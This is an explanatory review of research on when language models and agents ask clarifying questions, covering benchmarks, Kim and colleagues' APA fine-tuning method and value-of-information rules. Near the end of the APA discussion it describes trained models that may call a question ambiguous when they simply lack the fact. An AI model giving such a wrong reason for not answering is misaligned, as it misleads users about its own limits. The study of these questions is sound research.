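Su and Cardie argue that models often recognise ambiguity but don't show it, and that missing knowledge is not the main problem. They tested six OpenAI models, two Claude models and two Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which 425 were clear. The models answered the questions in one test and judged whether each question was ambiguous in another. GPT-5 nano then checked whether each reply in the first test contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The table shows results for seven of the ten models.

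| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
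| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and about 80% of the ambiguous questions. Yet seven of the ten gave an answer in more than 95% of their replies to such questions, and the other three did so in 86% to 93%.

The second column of figures weakens the claim that the models recognized the ambiguity. GPT-4.1 labeled three quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also half of the clear ones. It also labeled 52% of the specific versions ambiguous, although annotators had written those to have only one reading. Across all ten models, the rate averaged only 12 percentage points higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. Qwen2.5 14B barely distinguished the two. GPT-4 rarely labeled anything ambiguous, so there is little evidence that it recognized ambiguity and answered anyway.

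If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for 434 of the questions annotators labeled ambiguous and 220 of those they labeled clear. By the annotators' labels, a third of its requests would have been unnecessary. But annotators can miss possible readings, so some of the 220 questions may have been ambiguous.

The prompts also encouraged different behaviour. In the judgement test, models were given a list of ways a question can be ambiguous and had to provide the possible interpretations. In the answering test, they were told to answer the question directly, so a model that did so was following instructions. The scoring also didn't separate answers that covered several interpretations from answers that covered only one. GPT-5 nano would count a reply that named the actress in each version of *Annie* as a pure answer, just like a reply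 that named only one actress. The high answer rates therefore don't show how often models left out the other interpretations.

Results with retrieved documents support Su and Cardie's interpretation better. When they added Wikipedia passages to the prompt, the average rate of clarifying questions on ambiguous questions fell from 1.2% to 0.4%. Many models also became less likely to call any question ambiguous, so Su and Cardie conclude that the passages mainly act as a cue that a question is answerable. But nine of the ten models became better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, and the average difference between how often models called each kind ambiguous rose from 12 to 21 percentage points. A lack of awareness can't explain why the models asked less often while their judgements improved.

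Herlihy and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4. With its default prompt, it usually answered directly even when a request lacked important information. It did much the same when prompted to consider whether it had enough information. When prompted to ask about important missing factors, it asked questions if the request was vague and answered directly if it was complete. GPT-4 could evidently detect missing information in these simple recommendation tasks, but it needed an instruction to ask for it.

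Instructions don't always work so well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that the models they prompted either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The first failure is to be expected from models that judge half of all clear questions ambiguous.

Most of the models Su and Cardie tested are now old, and the newest OpenAI model among them, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. It is unclear which Claude models they used, because the main text names 3.5 models while an appendix lists identifiers for 4.5 models.

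### How often current agents ask

Newer measurements mostly concern agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. A wrong guess can matter more here, because an agent may act on it before the user sees any result.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and tools. It used six underspecified versions of each of 48 computer tasks, with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. For example, one original task was to give a precise count of the lines in a file, and the version with an ambiguous goal was only to give a suitable summary. A run succeeded if the agent completed the original task and obeyed all its constraints.

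| Underspecified part | Runs in which the agent asked | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 5.8% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 4.9% | 0.0% |

With full instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded. The researchers never replied to the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed. To estimate the effect of replying, they assigned each run in which an agent asked a question that agent's success rate with full instructions. By this estimate, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 25.0% to 31.6% when it was ambiguous. Most of the agents that could have benefited from a reply never asked a question.

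The zero for missing constraints is partly due to the scoring, which failed agents for breaking rules that the instructions no longer mentioned. The tasks with ambiguous constraints are better evidence that agents rarely ask for clarification. In those tasks, agents had some indication of a restriction but not its exact limits, and they asked in fewer than 6% of runs.

The harness affected how often models asked for clarification as much as the choice of model did. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of underspecified runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 3.0% with one called OpenClaw. The model was the same, so training can't explain the difference. A low rate in one product is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would ask in another.

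*AM-Bench* counted questions that agents asked in their ordinary replies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) instead gave models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each model 100 times on underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Agents that write research reports rarely ask for clarification, even when a question is vague. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined which details three researchers left out of their first queries to such an agent, then removed the same kinds of detail from existing test questions. On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the set of questions, and showed no sign of noticing the missing details in 55% to 74%. Two smaller agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in 2%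 of runs or fewer. All three agents' scores for meeting the needs in the original question fell by 26% to 65%. For the two agents that gave explicit citations, the share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for did not change significantly. On the vaguest versions, it was about 51% for DR Tulu and 69% for GPT-5.4. Checking a report's citations is therefore unlikely to reveal that it addresses the wrong question.

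Two benchmarks reviewed in *AgentAbstain* (2026) found similar failures. In one, all ten models tested asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem got worse as conversations got longer. In the other, agents tended to make up missing details that a tool needed instead of asking the user for them.

### The case for answering directly

These rates alone don't establish how often a model should ask, because replying to a question takes the user time and may not change anything. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, a wrong answer is worth 0, and having to reply to a clarifying question subtracts 0.1. For the two *MasterChef Junior* programmes, with users split 60 to 40, a direct answer is worth 0.6 on average and asking is worth 0.9. If 95% of users meant the American programme, a direct answer would be worth 0.95, more than the 0.9 for asking, so the model should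 answer.

AmbigQA's labels don't separate these two cases, and some of the 575 questions that Su and Cardie used may have one reading that almost everyone intends. A model would be right to answer those questions directly, although Su and Cardie treat its silence about the ambiguity as a fault.

Users can also correct a wrong guess. If they always notice one, answering the 60/40 question directly adds a turn for 40% of them, while asking a clarifying question adds a turn for everyone. However, users may miss some errors. Someone who had the 2014 film of *Annie* in mind would probably notice an answer about the 1982 one, but a British viewer might not realise that an air date was American. A correction also comes too late if an agent has already deleted a file or opened private data.

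The model can avoid both drawbacks by answering more than one reading of the question, or by stating which reading it has assumed. Either works well when there are only two or three readings with short answers, but less well for film recommendations, where Herlihy and colleagues found that clarifying questions were the shortest replies on average. They used length as a rough measure of the reader's effort.

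Experiments confirm that some missing details matter much more than others. Wen and colleagues tested the agent DR Tulu with a question about using tranexamic acid, a drug that controls bleeding, after tonsil removal. When they removed the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When they removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how methotrexate treats eczema, the agent still got full marks. Across the study, removing users' preferences, such as what they wanted compared or the format they wanted, made no statistically significant difference in five of nine comparisons. Some of these comparisons used few questions, in one case only 27, so they could have missed moderate effects.

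Stating an assumption did not reliably prevent a loss of quality in the reports. In three of four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it showed no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice the gaps that are hardest to fill, in which case the assumptions didn't cause the loss. Users can still see what to correct when the agent states its assumption.

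*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, found that extra questions could waste users' effort without improving the outcome, because they also brought irrelevant information into the prompt. That study used simulated users, as did Herlihy and colleagues. Herlihy and colleagues cite studies of search engines and older conversation systems that found people do engage with clarifying questions, but it is less clear how many questions people will tolerate from a chatbot.

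### OpenAI's written rules

Developers also decide how often a model should ask. OpenAI sets out its intentions in the Model Spec, a "formal framework for model behavior" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The February 2025 version includes the rules "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Express uncertainty", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Both are guidelines, the kind of rule that context can override most easily. The rule against lying ranks higher.

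In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) connected the two rules to different kinds of error. An agent may misunderstand the task, so it should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". It may also understand the task but carry it out badly, and expressing uncertainty is one way to limit that harm, along with controlling side effects. The rules therefore prescribe different responses to doubt about what the user meant and doubt about the facts.

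According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", clarified how models should handle false premises, and removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering.

A rule to ask "as appropriate" sets no threshold, so a low rate of asking doesn't necessarily break it. But when the limit on which data an agent may open is unclear, the agent's action depends on an assumption. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna asked in at most 1.4% of runs with ambiguous constraints with any harness. GPT-5.6 Sol asked just as rarely with three of the harnesses, but in 13.2% of runs with OpenClaw.

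## Training a model on the ambiguity it perceives: Kim et al. 2024

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models to ask for clarification when the models themselves find a question ambiguous. They reasoned that ordinary training doesn't explicitly teach a model to point out ambiguity, so a model may notice that a question has several readings and still answer only one. They also reasoned that what a model finds ambiguous depends on what it knows, so annotators' labels may be the wrong guide to when a particular model should ask.

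Kim et al.'s examples show that models can interpret the same question differently. When asked "When did the revolution begin?", Llama 2 7B answered 1917, Mistral 7B answered 1789 and Llama 2 13B answered 1775. These dates are right for the Russian, French and American revolutions respectively, but no model mentioned the other two. This doesn't prove that the models' knowledge differed, since the training data for each probably covered all three revolutions.

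Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, tested the second premise more directly. They gave each model the specific versions annotators had written of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, and counted a reading as available only if the model gave the right answer to that version at least nine times out of ten. Larger models had more readings available, but even the strongest fell well short of the number annotators had listed. One model may therefore have two answers to choose between on a question for which another model has only one.

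### How the method selects its training examples

The method, Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity (APA), has four stages. In the first, the model answers the 10,036 training questions from AmbigQA, of which annotators labelled 5,287 clear and 4,749 ambiguous. A program then sorts the questions by whether the model handled them correctly, which means matching the reference answer if the question is clear and asking for clarification if it is ambiguous. Untrained models almost never ask for clarification, so the failures include nearly all the ambiguous questions as well as the clear ones the model got wrong.

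In the second stage, the model rewrites each question it failed on. The prompt tells it to add details such as a place or a date if the question is ambiguous, and to repeat the question unchanged if it is clear. The researchers then compare how predictable the wording of the two versions is to the model. At each position in a question, the model assigns a probability p(v) to every token v that could come next. The entropy of these probabilities measures how unsure the model is:

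entropy at a position = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and about 3 if it considers 20 tokens equally likely. Averaging over the N tokens of a question gives

average entropy = Σ (entropy at each position) ÷ N

and the fall from the original to the rewrite is the information gain:

information gain = average entropy of the original − average entropy of the rewrite

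If the gain is above 0.1, the method treats the question as ambiguous to that model, regardless of how annotators labeled it. The rationale is that a model can usefully fill in a vague question only if it knows the relevant details, and adding those details should make the wording more predictable. If the question needs no added details, or the model knows nothing about it, the wording should stay about as predictable as before.

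One of the study's examples is "How many pages in a brave new world?" The model's rewrite replaced "a" with "the 1932 edition of the book" and added "by Aldous Huxley" at the end. Kim and colleagues don't give the entropies, so the following calculation uses invented numbers. It counts each word as one token and ignores the question mark. If the entropies of the original's eight words add up to 24, the average is 3.0. If those of the rewrite's 16 words add up to 40, the average is 2.5. The information gain is then 0.5, and the question counts as ambiguous.

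The third stage supplies the response the model should learn to give. In one version, APA-fixed, a program picks one of three standard sentences, such as "Your question is ambiguous. Can you clarify your question?" In the other, APA-generated, the model compares its rewrite with the original and generates a question about whatever it added. For a question about *Brave New World*, it wrote "Which edition of the book are you interested in?"

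In the fourth stage, the researchers fine-tune the model on equal numbers of these requests and questions it had already handled correctly, so that it learns to ask for clarification without losing its ability to answer. For Llama 2 7B, this came to 3,088 examples, 1,544 of each kind. A threshold of 0.3 would have given the same total, which implies that the number of correctly handled questions set the limit. When that happens, the method keeps the questions with the largest gains, so the ambiguous half came from roughly the top 18% of the questions that the model had failed on. Training took about half an hour on one graphics processor because it adjusted only a small set of added weights.

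Annotators' labels still limit what the model is trained to do. If they labelled a question ambiguous but rewriting it brings no information gain, the method drops the question instead of training the model to answer it. The method uses perceived ambiguity only to choose which of the questions the model failed on become examples of asking for clarification. It therefore never trains the model to ask about a question that was labelled clear and answered correctly, however large the information gain might have been.

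The *Brave New World* question was one of these failures. Annotators had labelled it clear, so it must have reached the second stage because the model's response didn't match their answer. Kim and colleagues present it in one place as a successful clarification and in another as a misclassification. They suggest the misclassification arose because films, songs and different versions of the book share the title. But page counts vary between editions, so the annotators may have been wrong to label the question clear.

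### Test sets, scores and baselines

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, and tested them on five sets of questions outside the training data. Two sets come from SituatedQA, where the answer to a question depends on a place (SituatedQA-Geo) or a date (SituatedQA-Temp). The researchers made the other three by having GPT-4o remove details from questions in existing collections. GPT-4o and then human annotators checked that the new questions were ambiguous. For example, a question about who wrote *Anna Karenina* became "Who wrote a 19th century novel?"

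Two scores measure the results. Each is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For ambiguity F1, precision is the share of the model's clarification requests that concern ambiguous questions, and recall is the share of ambiguous questions that lead to a request. For clear-question F1, precision is the share of the model's direct answers that are correct answers to clear questions, and recall is the share of clear questions that it answers correctly. Both scores therefore fall when the model answers an ambiguous question directly or requests clarification of a clear one.

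Simple programs marked the responses. An answer to a clear question counted as right if its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L, was above 0.3. So "4 July 1990" would pass even if the right answer were "4 July 1991", because two of the three words match. A response counted as a request for clarification if it contained a phrase from a list that included "ambiguous", "unclear", "not sure" and "clarify".

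Four baselines used only prompting. The first prompt asked for an answer, and the second also let the model answer "The question is ambiguous" where that applied. In the third, self-ask, the model answered and then judged whether the question was ambiguous. The fourth, sample repetition, measured what share of ten sampled answers matched the one the model gave without randomness. Cole and colleagues had tested this measure for deciding when to abstain. Questions scoring below a chosen threshold counted as ambiguous, although answers can also vary because the model doesn't know a fact.

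Three other baselines were fine-tuned on the annotators' labels. The first trained on all 10,036 questions, and the second on a random subset the same size as APA's training set. The third used a subset of the same size, with the ambiguous questions for which the model's answers had the highest entropy.

The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B on SituatedQA-Geo.

| Method | Training examples | Clear-question F1 | Ambiguity F1 |
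|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0 | 30.44 | 0.00 |
| Prompt that mentions ambiguity | 0 | 7.33 | 32.44 |
| Sample repetition | 0 | 6.83 | 34.43 |
| Self-ask | 0 | 29.66 | 8.18 |
| Random subset | 3,088 | 31.90 | 37.17 |
| High-entropy subset | 3,088 | 39.33 | 40.84 |
| All training questions | 10,036 | 37.67 | 41.45 |
| APA-fixed | 3,088 | 39.99 | 41.86 |
| APA-generated | 3,088 | 41.01 | 43.10 |

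With the plain prompt, the model never asked for clarification about an ambiguous question. Fine-tuning on all the labelled questions raised its ambiguity F1 to 41.45, and APA-generated reached 43.10 with less than a third as many examples. Most of the improvement came from training the model to ask at all, and choosing the examples by information gain added a little more. Using fewer examples shortens training but doesn't reduce annotation, because the first stage needs a label for every question and a reference answer for every clear one.

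The advantage of 1.65 points over training on everything is small for a test set with only 129 ambiguous questions. If the number of clarification requests stayed the same, it would mean correctly identifying three or four more of those questions as ambiguous. The overall pattern is more persuasive, because both versions of APA had a higher ambiguity F1 than every baseline, for all three models and on all five test sets. Some margins were also much larger. On the questions derived from TriviaQA, Mistral 7B scored 83.48 with APA-fixed and 76.38 after training on everything.

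### Whether information gain selects better examples

To test the selection rule by itself, Kim and colleagues kept the correctly handled questions fixed and changed how they chose the ambiguous ones. The table shows the ambiguity F1 of Llama 2 7B on four test sets.

| Questions used as ambiguous examples | SituatedQA-Geo | SituatedQA-Temp | From TriviaQA | From FreebaseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
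| Labelled ambiguous, smallest gain | 34.95 | 36.03 | 70.30 | 79.19 |
| Labelled ambiguous, chosen at random | 39.31 | 38.34 | 72.05 | 81.28 |
| Labelled ambiguous, largest gain | 40.96 | 39.33 | 73.95 | 82.23 |
| Largest gain, whatever the label (APA) | 43.10 | 41.89 | 75.74 | 84.90 |

On every test set, training on the questions with the largest information gain, among those annotators had labelled ambiguous, produced scores 3 to 6 points higher than training on those with the smallest, so information gain is useful for choosing examples. Ignoring the labels added another 2 to 3 points on each set, even though the ambiguous half could then include questions that annotators considered clear.

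Kim and colleagues attribute this to perceived ambiguity. They argue that teaching a model to ask about a question that seems clear to it would be confusing. Errors in the labels might also explain part of the result. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) rechecked 1,679 AmbigQA questions and changed 206 labels from ambiguous to clear and 15 from clear to ambiguous. For example, annotators had labelled a question ambiguous because the location of the oldest bristlecone pine could be given as a peak, a state or a country, but all three describe the same place. Tang and colleagues rejected a question about the latest iPhone software for a similar reason, because its supposed readings were the latest versions in different years. If rewriting such questions tends to bring little gain, APA would do better partly by leaving out bad examples. Kim and colleagues didn't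 compare the two explanations.

Training a model to ask can also make it ask about questions that it used to answer correctly. The researchers measured this with the misaligned clarification request rate:

rate = clear questions answered correctly before training but met with a request afterwards ÷ all clear questions answered correctly before training

According to the study, APA had the lowest rate of the trained methods in every comparison, but the rates are shown only in a chart. The measure leaves out needless requests for clarification about clear questions that the model had previously answered wrongly. Those requests are also unhelpful, because the user has nothing to clarify.

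### Results on clear questions

Kim and colleagues write that APA performs better than the baselines on all the datasets, but this is true only for ambiguity F1. On SituatedQA-Geo, Mistral 7B had a clear-question F1 of 38.43 with APA-fixed and 39.55 with APA-generated, compared with 47.34 with the high-entropy subset and 41.42 with the random subset. Llama 2 13B also did worse with APA on that test set, scoring 31.31 and 34.04 with the two versions and 40.19 with the high-entropy subset. In the other 13 combinations of model and test set, at least one version of APA had the best clear-question score, though for Llama 2 7B on SituatedQA-Temp it led by only 0.10 points.

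In these two cases the methods offer different trade-offs. For Mistral 7B on SituatedQA-Geo, the high-entropy subset gave an ambiguity F1 of 29.49, compared with about 42 for APA. A developer whose users mostly ask clear questions might prefer the high-entropy subset. The study doesn't establish how to weigh missed ambiguities against needless requests for clarification.

The gains over plain prompting also need careful interpretation. Mistral 7B's F1 on clear questions in SituatedQA-Geo was only 11.29 with the plain prompt and at least 35 for every trained version, but training on a random subset was enough to produce most of this gain. Fine-tuning probably helped partly by teaching the model to answer briefly, since a long response has less word overlap with a short reference answer.

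### The score for always asking

A model that asked for clarification on every question would have perfect recall for ambiguous questions, and its precision would equal the share of test questions that are ambiguous. SituatedQA-Geo has 129 ambiguous questions and 506 clear ones, so precision would be 129 ÷ 635, or 20.3%, and ambiguity F1 would be 33.77. The table compares this hypothetical model with two trained ones.

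| Test set | Clear / ambiguous questions | Always asking | Llama 2 7B, all training questions | Llama 2 7B, APA-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SituatedQA-Geo | 506 / 129 | 33.77 | 41.45 | 43.10 |
| SituatedQA-Temp | 2,795 / 876 | 38.53 | 36.92 | 41.89 |
| From TriviaQA | 500 / 500 | 66.67 | 71.25 | 75.74 |
| From WebQuestions | 500 / 500 | 66.67 | 73.84 | 76.64 |
| From FreebaseQA | 500 / 500 | 66.67 | 80.34 | 84.90 |

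Plain prompting scores 0, but a model with no ability to detect ambiguity could get more than three quarters of the way to 43.10 by always asking for clarification. On SituatedQA-Temp, APA-generated scores only about 3 points above always asking, and training on all the questions scores below it. A model that always asked would be useless as an assistant, and its F1 on clear questions would be 0. The trained models are better because they can, to some extent, both answer clear questions and ask about ambiguous ones.

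With Llama 2 7B, sample repetition scored 34.43 on SituatedQA-Geo and 38.43 on SituatedQA-Temp, almost exactly what always asking would score, and its F1 on clear questions was below 9 on both. At the threshold the researchers chose, it evidently classified nearly every question in these two sets as ambiguous.

A model with an ambiguity F1 of 43.10 could still make many needless clarification requests. If the model asked about 103 of the 129 ambiguous questions in SituatedQA-Geo (80%), it would also have to ask about roughly 246 of the 506 clear ones to get that score. If it asked about only half of the ambiguous questions, about 62% of its requests would still concern clear ones.

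Scores are much higher on the three sets that GPT-4o helped to create, even compared with always asking. Those questions may be easier to recognise because GPT-4o removed the name or detail that identified the subject. Some may also not be ambiguous in the usual sense. Lee and colleagues call a question ambiguous only if it has valid answers that can't all be true under one reading. "Who wrote a 19th century novel?" isn't ambiguous by this definition, because Tolstoy and Dickens are both right answers under the same reading. People rarely leave real questions open in this way.

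### Whether the entropy measures ambiguity or specificity

Information gain measures how predictable a question's wording is, which can change even when the number of readings doesn't. In the invented *Brave New World* example, suppose the model had added only "by Aldous Huxley". These words are easy to predict after the title, so their entropies might add up to 1.2. The average entropy would then be 25.2 ÷ 11, or 2.29, and the information gain would be 0.71. That is more than the 0.5 for the rewrite that named an edition, although the author's name doesn't settle which edition the user means.

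The method also can't establish whether the model knows of several readings, because it uses only one rewrite. A model that knows about just one national championship, in tennis, could add "tennis" to a question about "the national championship" and gain as much as a model that knows about ten championships. Yet the question is clear to the first model under the study's definition.

Longer rewrites don't always produce enough of a gain, however. One model more than doubled the length of a question about the fifth season of the Kannada version of *Bigg Boss* by explaining that the show is an Indian reality television series, but the gain stayed below the threshold. False details may not help either. When a model dated the song "Don't Mess Around with Jim" to the 1960s, although it came out in 1972, the method classified the question as clear. Annotators had labelled the question ambiguous,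 and Kim and colleagues argue that it should count as unknown to the model.

Later tests suggest that information gain is a weak detector of ambiguity by itself. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) applied it to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 ambiguous and 1,000 clear questions from each of two datasets. It classified 54% to 60% of questions correctly on AmbigQA and 56% to 62% on SituatedQA, compared with 50% for guessing. They used a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and a different threshold might have done better.

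This result is consistent with the selection experiment, because a measure can be a poor detector and still pick out a useful group of training examples. A detector has to classify every question, including those near the threshold, whereas APA trained Llama 2 7B only on the questions with the largest gains.

Zhang and colleagues got far better results with probes that read the models' activations. These probes were right 91% to 95% of the time on AmbigQA. But the clear questions were more specific versions of the ambiguous ones. For example, the clear version of a question about the most valuable player at the 2018 All-Star game added that it was the NBA game. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the added detail rather than the ambiguity. As a check, Zhang and colleagues tested probes limited to one or three neurons on 1,000 mostly clear trivia questions, and the probes classified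 89% to 98.5% of them as clear. But trivia questions tend to be detailed too, so a better test would use clear questions with few details and ambiguous ones with many.

*CLAIM* (2026) instead measures how a clarification changes the answers, rather than the wording. It has several models answer a question, groups their answers by meaning and measures the entropy across the groups. It repeats this after a simulated user has replied to a clarifying question, and defines information gain as the drop in entropy. By this measure, adding "by Aldous Huxley" should bring little or no gain if the models already took the question to be about his novel, because their page counts would stay the same. Specifying an edition could bring a large gain, but only if the models knew its page count.

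Changing the measure in this way may not be enough. Tang and colleagues tested a modified form of APA's information gain, based on the meanings of the answers, along with several other measures. They used the measures to predict whether a model could correctly answer at least two readings of a question, which is close to what perceived ambiguity is meant to be. Most of the existing measures did little better than chance. Tang and colleagues didn't test the original formula, so the result doesn't apply directly to it.

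Lee and colleagues reported results for the whole training method on Llama 2 7B and the newer Qwen2.5 14B, but scored only whether a model classified questions correctly. On factual questions from their own benchmark, APA had an ambiguity F1 of 52.24 with Llama and 50.88 with Qwen, while a baseline that labelled every question ambiguous scored 49.70. On a set of questions derived from TriviaQA, much as the original set was, APA with Llama scored 25.53, far below the 75.74 in the 2024 study.

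These figures are hard to interpret as a failed replication because Lee and colleagues built their own test questions and trained on their own benchmark. They may also have run a different method, since an appendix describes APA as relying on how much a model's answers vary, which is different from the entropy of a question's wording. Their objection to the underlying idea doesn't depend on the rerun. If ambiguity is relative to a model, the right behaviour changes with each update, and the developer has to repeat the selection and training. That takes little computing time for models of this size but could take much more for a large commercial model.

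### What the requests would be worth to users

The tests end with the model's first response, so they can't show whether a request for clarification leads to the answer the user wanted. Several later methods train or test models with simulated user replies.

The score also doesn't depend on what the model asks the user to clarify. The standard sentence "Your question is ambiguous. Can you clarify your question?" leaves the user to work out what was unclear, but it gets the same credit as asking which edition of a book the user means. APA-fixed, which uses only such sentences, had a higher ambiguity F1 than APA-generated in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and test set, so a developer choosing between them by this score would usually pick the version that helps users less. Kim and colleagues suggest that writing a specific request is harder to learn.

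The specific requests could also fail to ask about the detail that the model's own rewrite had added. For a question about where *The Old Man and the Sea* was published, the rewrite correctly added a country, but the model asked, "What is the book the title refers to?" For a question about the last winner of the Triple Crown in horse racing, the rewrite added the year 2015, but the model said only that it was not sure and wanted more information. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

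Some good responses would have counted as failures. "Which edition do you mean?" contains none of the listed phrases, so the program would not have recognised it as a request for clarification. A response that covered every reading would also have failed unless it used one of the phrases. Kim and colleagues decided against presenting all the answers because there may be too many. That is true of "Who wrote a 19th century novel?", but the ambiguous AmbigQA questions in Su and Cardie's sample had only about four specific versions each, so a short response could often cover them.

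Even if the method worked perfectly, some users would get the wrong answer. Tang and colleagues give the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film would perceive no ambiguity, so the method would have it answer directly. A user who meant the older film would get the wrong name. The model could avoid this by saying which film it has assumed, even if it hasn't learned the other answer.

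### Requests in place of missing facts

The study didn't test overconfidence about facts. The models gave no confidence levels, and the researchers didn't measure calibration. A wrong answer to a clear question counted the same whether the model stated it firmly or with doubt, unless the answer contained a listed phrase. "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1994" would count as a request for clarification because it contains "not sure". The scores therefore don't distinguish doubt about the user's meaning from doubt about the facts.

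The training data may also mix ambiguity with missing knowledge. A question labelled clear can become an example of asking for clarification only if the model got it wrong. Some of these questions, such as the one about *Brave New World*, may really have several readings. For others, the model may just lack the fact, and the training teaches it to call the question ambiguous. R-Tuning, which also sorts questions by whether the model answered them correctly, trains the model to say it is unsure in such cases.

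This could explain one of the study's more surprising results. Kim and colleagues note that APA raised clear-question F1 even though the examples of answering came only from questions the model could already answer. The study doesn't report the real counts, so the ones below are hypothetical, but they closely reproduce the scores of Llama 2 7B on SituatedQA-Geo.

| Outcome | Plain prompt | After APA-generated |
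|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question, model asks | 0 | 91 |
| Ambiguous question, model answers | 129 | 38 |
| Clear question, right answer | 174 | 174 |
| Clear question, wrong answer | 332 | 130 |
| Clear question, model asks | 0 | 202 |

In this scenario, clear-question F1 rises from about 30 to 41 and ambiguity F1 from 0 to 43, but the model answers no more clear questions correctly than before. It has replaced 202 wrong answers with requests for clarification. The rate of misaligned requests could be zero, because that measure includes only questions that the model used to get right. The same scores could also result from more right answers and fewer requests.

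Users would see fewer wrong answers, but the model would be giving them the wrong reason for not answering. Someone who asks a clear question and is told that it is ambiguous may spend time rewording it, and the model still won't know the answer. If the model said "I don't know", the user would know to look elsewhere. Researchers could find out which kind of doubt a trained model was expressing by supplying the missing fact in the prompt. The model should then answer if it had only lacked the fact, but still ask for clarification if it was unsure what the user meant.

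## Later methods for teaching models when and what to ask

Most methods since Kim and colleagues' study continue the conversation past the model's first response, usually with a second model playing the user. They reward the first model based on what the user's reply then allows it to do.

### The ask-or-answer rule

A clarifying question is worth asking if the improvement it should bring exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. The rule comes from the decision theory of the 1950s and 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models:

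value of a question = expected value of the best response after the user's reply − value of the best response now

The model should ask only if this value is greater than the cost of the question.

If a right answer is worth 1 in the 60/40 *MasterChef Junior* example, giving the American date is worth 0.6 on average. Asking first raises the average to 1 if the model knows both dates, so asking is worthwhile when the inconvenience to the user is less than the gain of 0.4.

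The value of asking also depends on how likely the model is to answer correctly once the user has clarified. If it has only a 25% chance of getting the British date right, asking raises the average from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, a gain of just 0.1. The user's meaning is as uncertain as before, but the reply improves the model's answers less.

Whether a model should ask a question also depends on the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10. If a model is 60% sure in both cases and one question would settle the answer, asking raises its expected score by 0.4 points for the animal and 4 for the disease. If each question deducts 0.5 points, the model should ask only about the disease. A model that asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold would treat the two cases the same way.

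The method needs no training. GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash assigns probabilities to what the user might want, proposes questions, and estimates how each possible reply would change those probabilities. It then asks the most valuable question, or acts if no question would help enough to justify asking it. On tasks including diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

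The method's weak point is its reliance on the model's own probability estimates. If the model assigned a 95% probability to the American programme, it would value the question at 0.05 instead of its true value of 0.4. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, it would answer directly. Overconfidence about the user's meaning can therefore stop a model from asking even if it has identified a second reading.

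The burden on the user is also hard to estimate. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) consider users who can correct a wrong response afterwards. If a correction reduces the value of the outcome by k, answering with the American date is worth 1 − 0.4k, so asking is worthwhile only if it reduces the value by less than 0.4k. Their method takes such corrections into account. Ordinary reasoning agents did not adapt well, and asked for clarification less often as reasoning effort increased.

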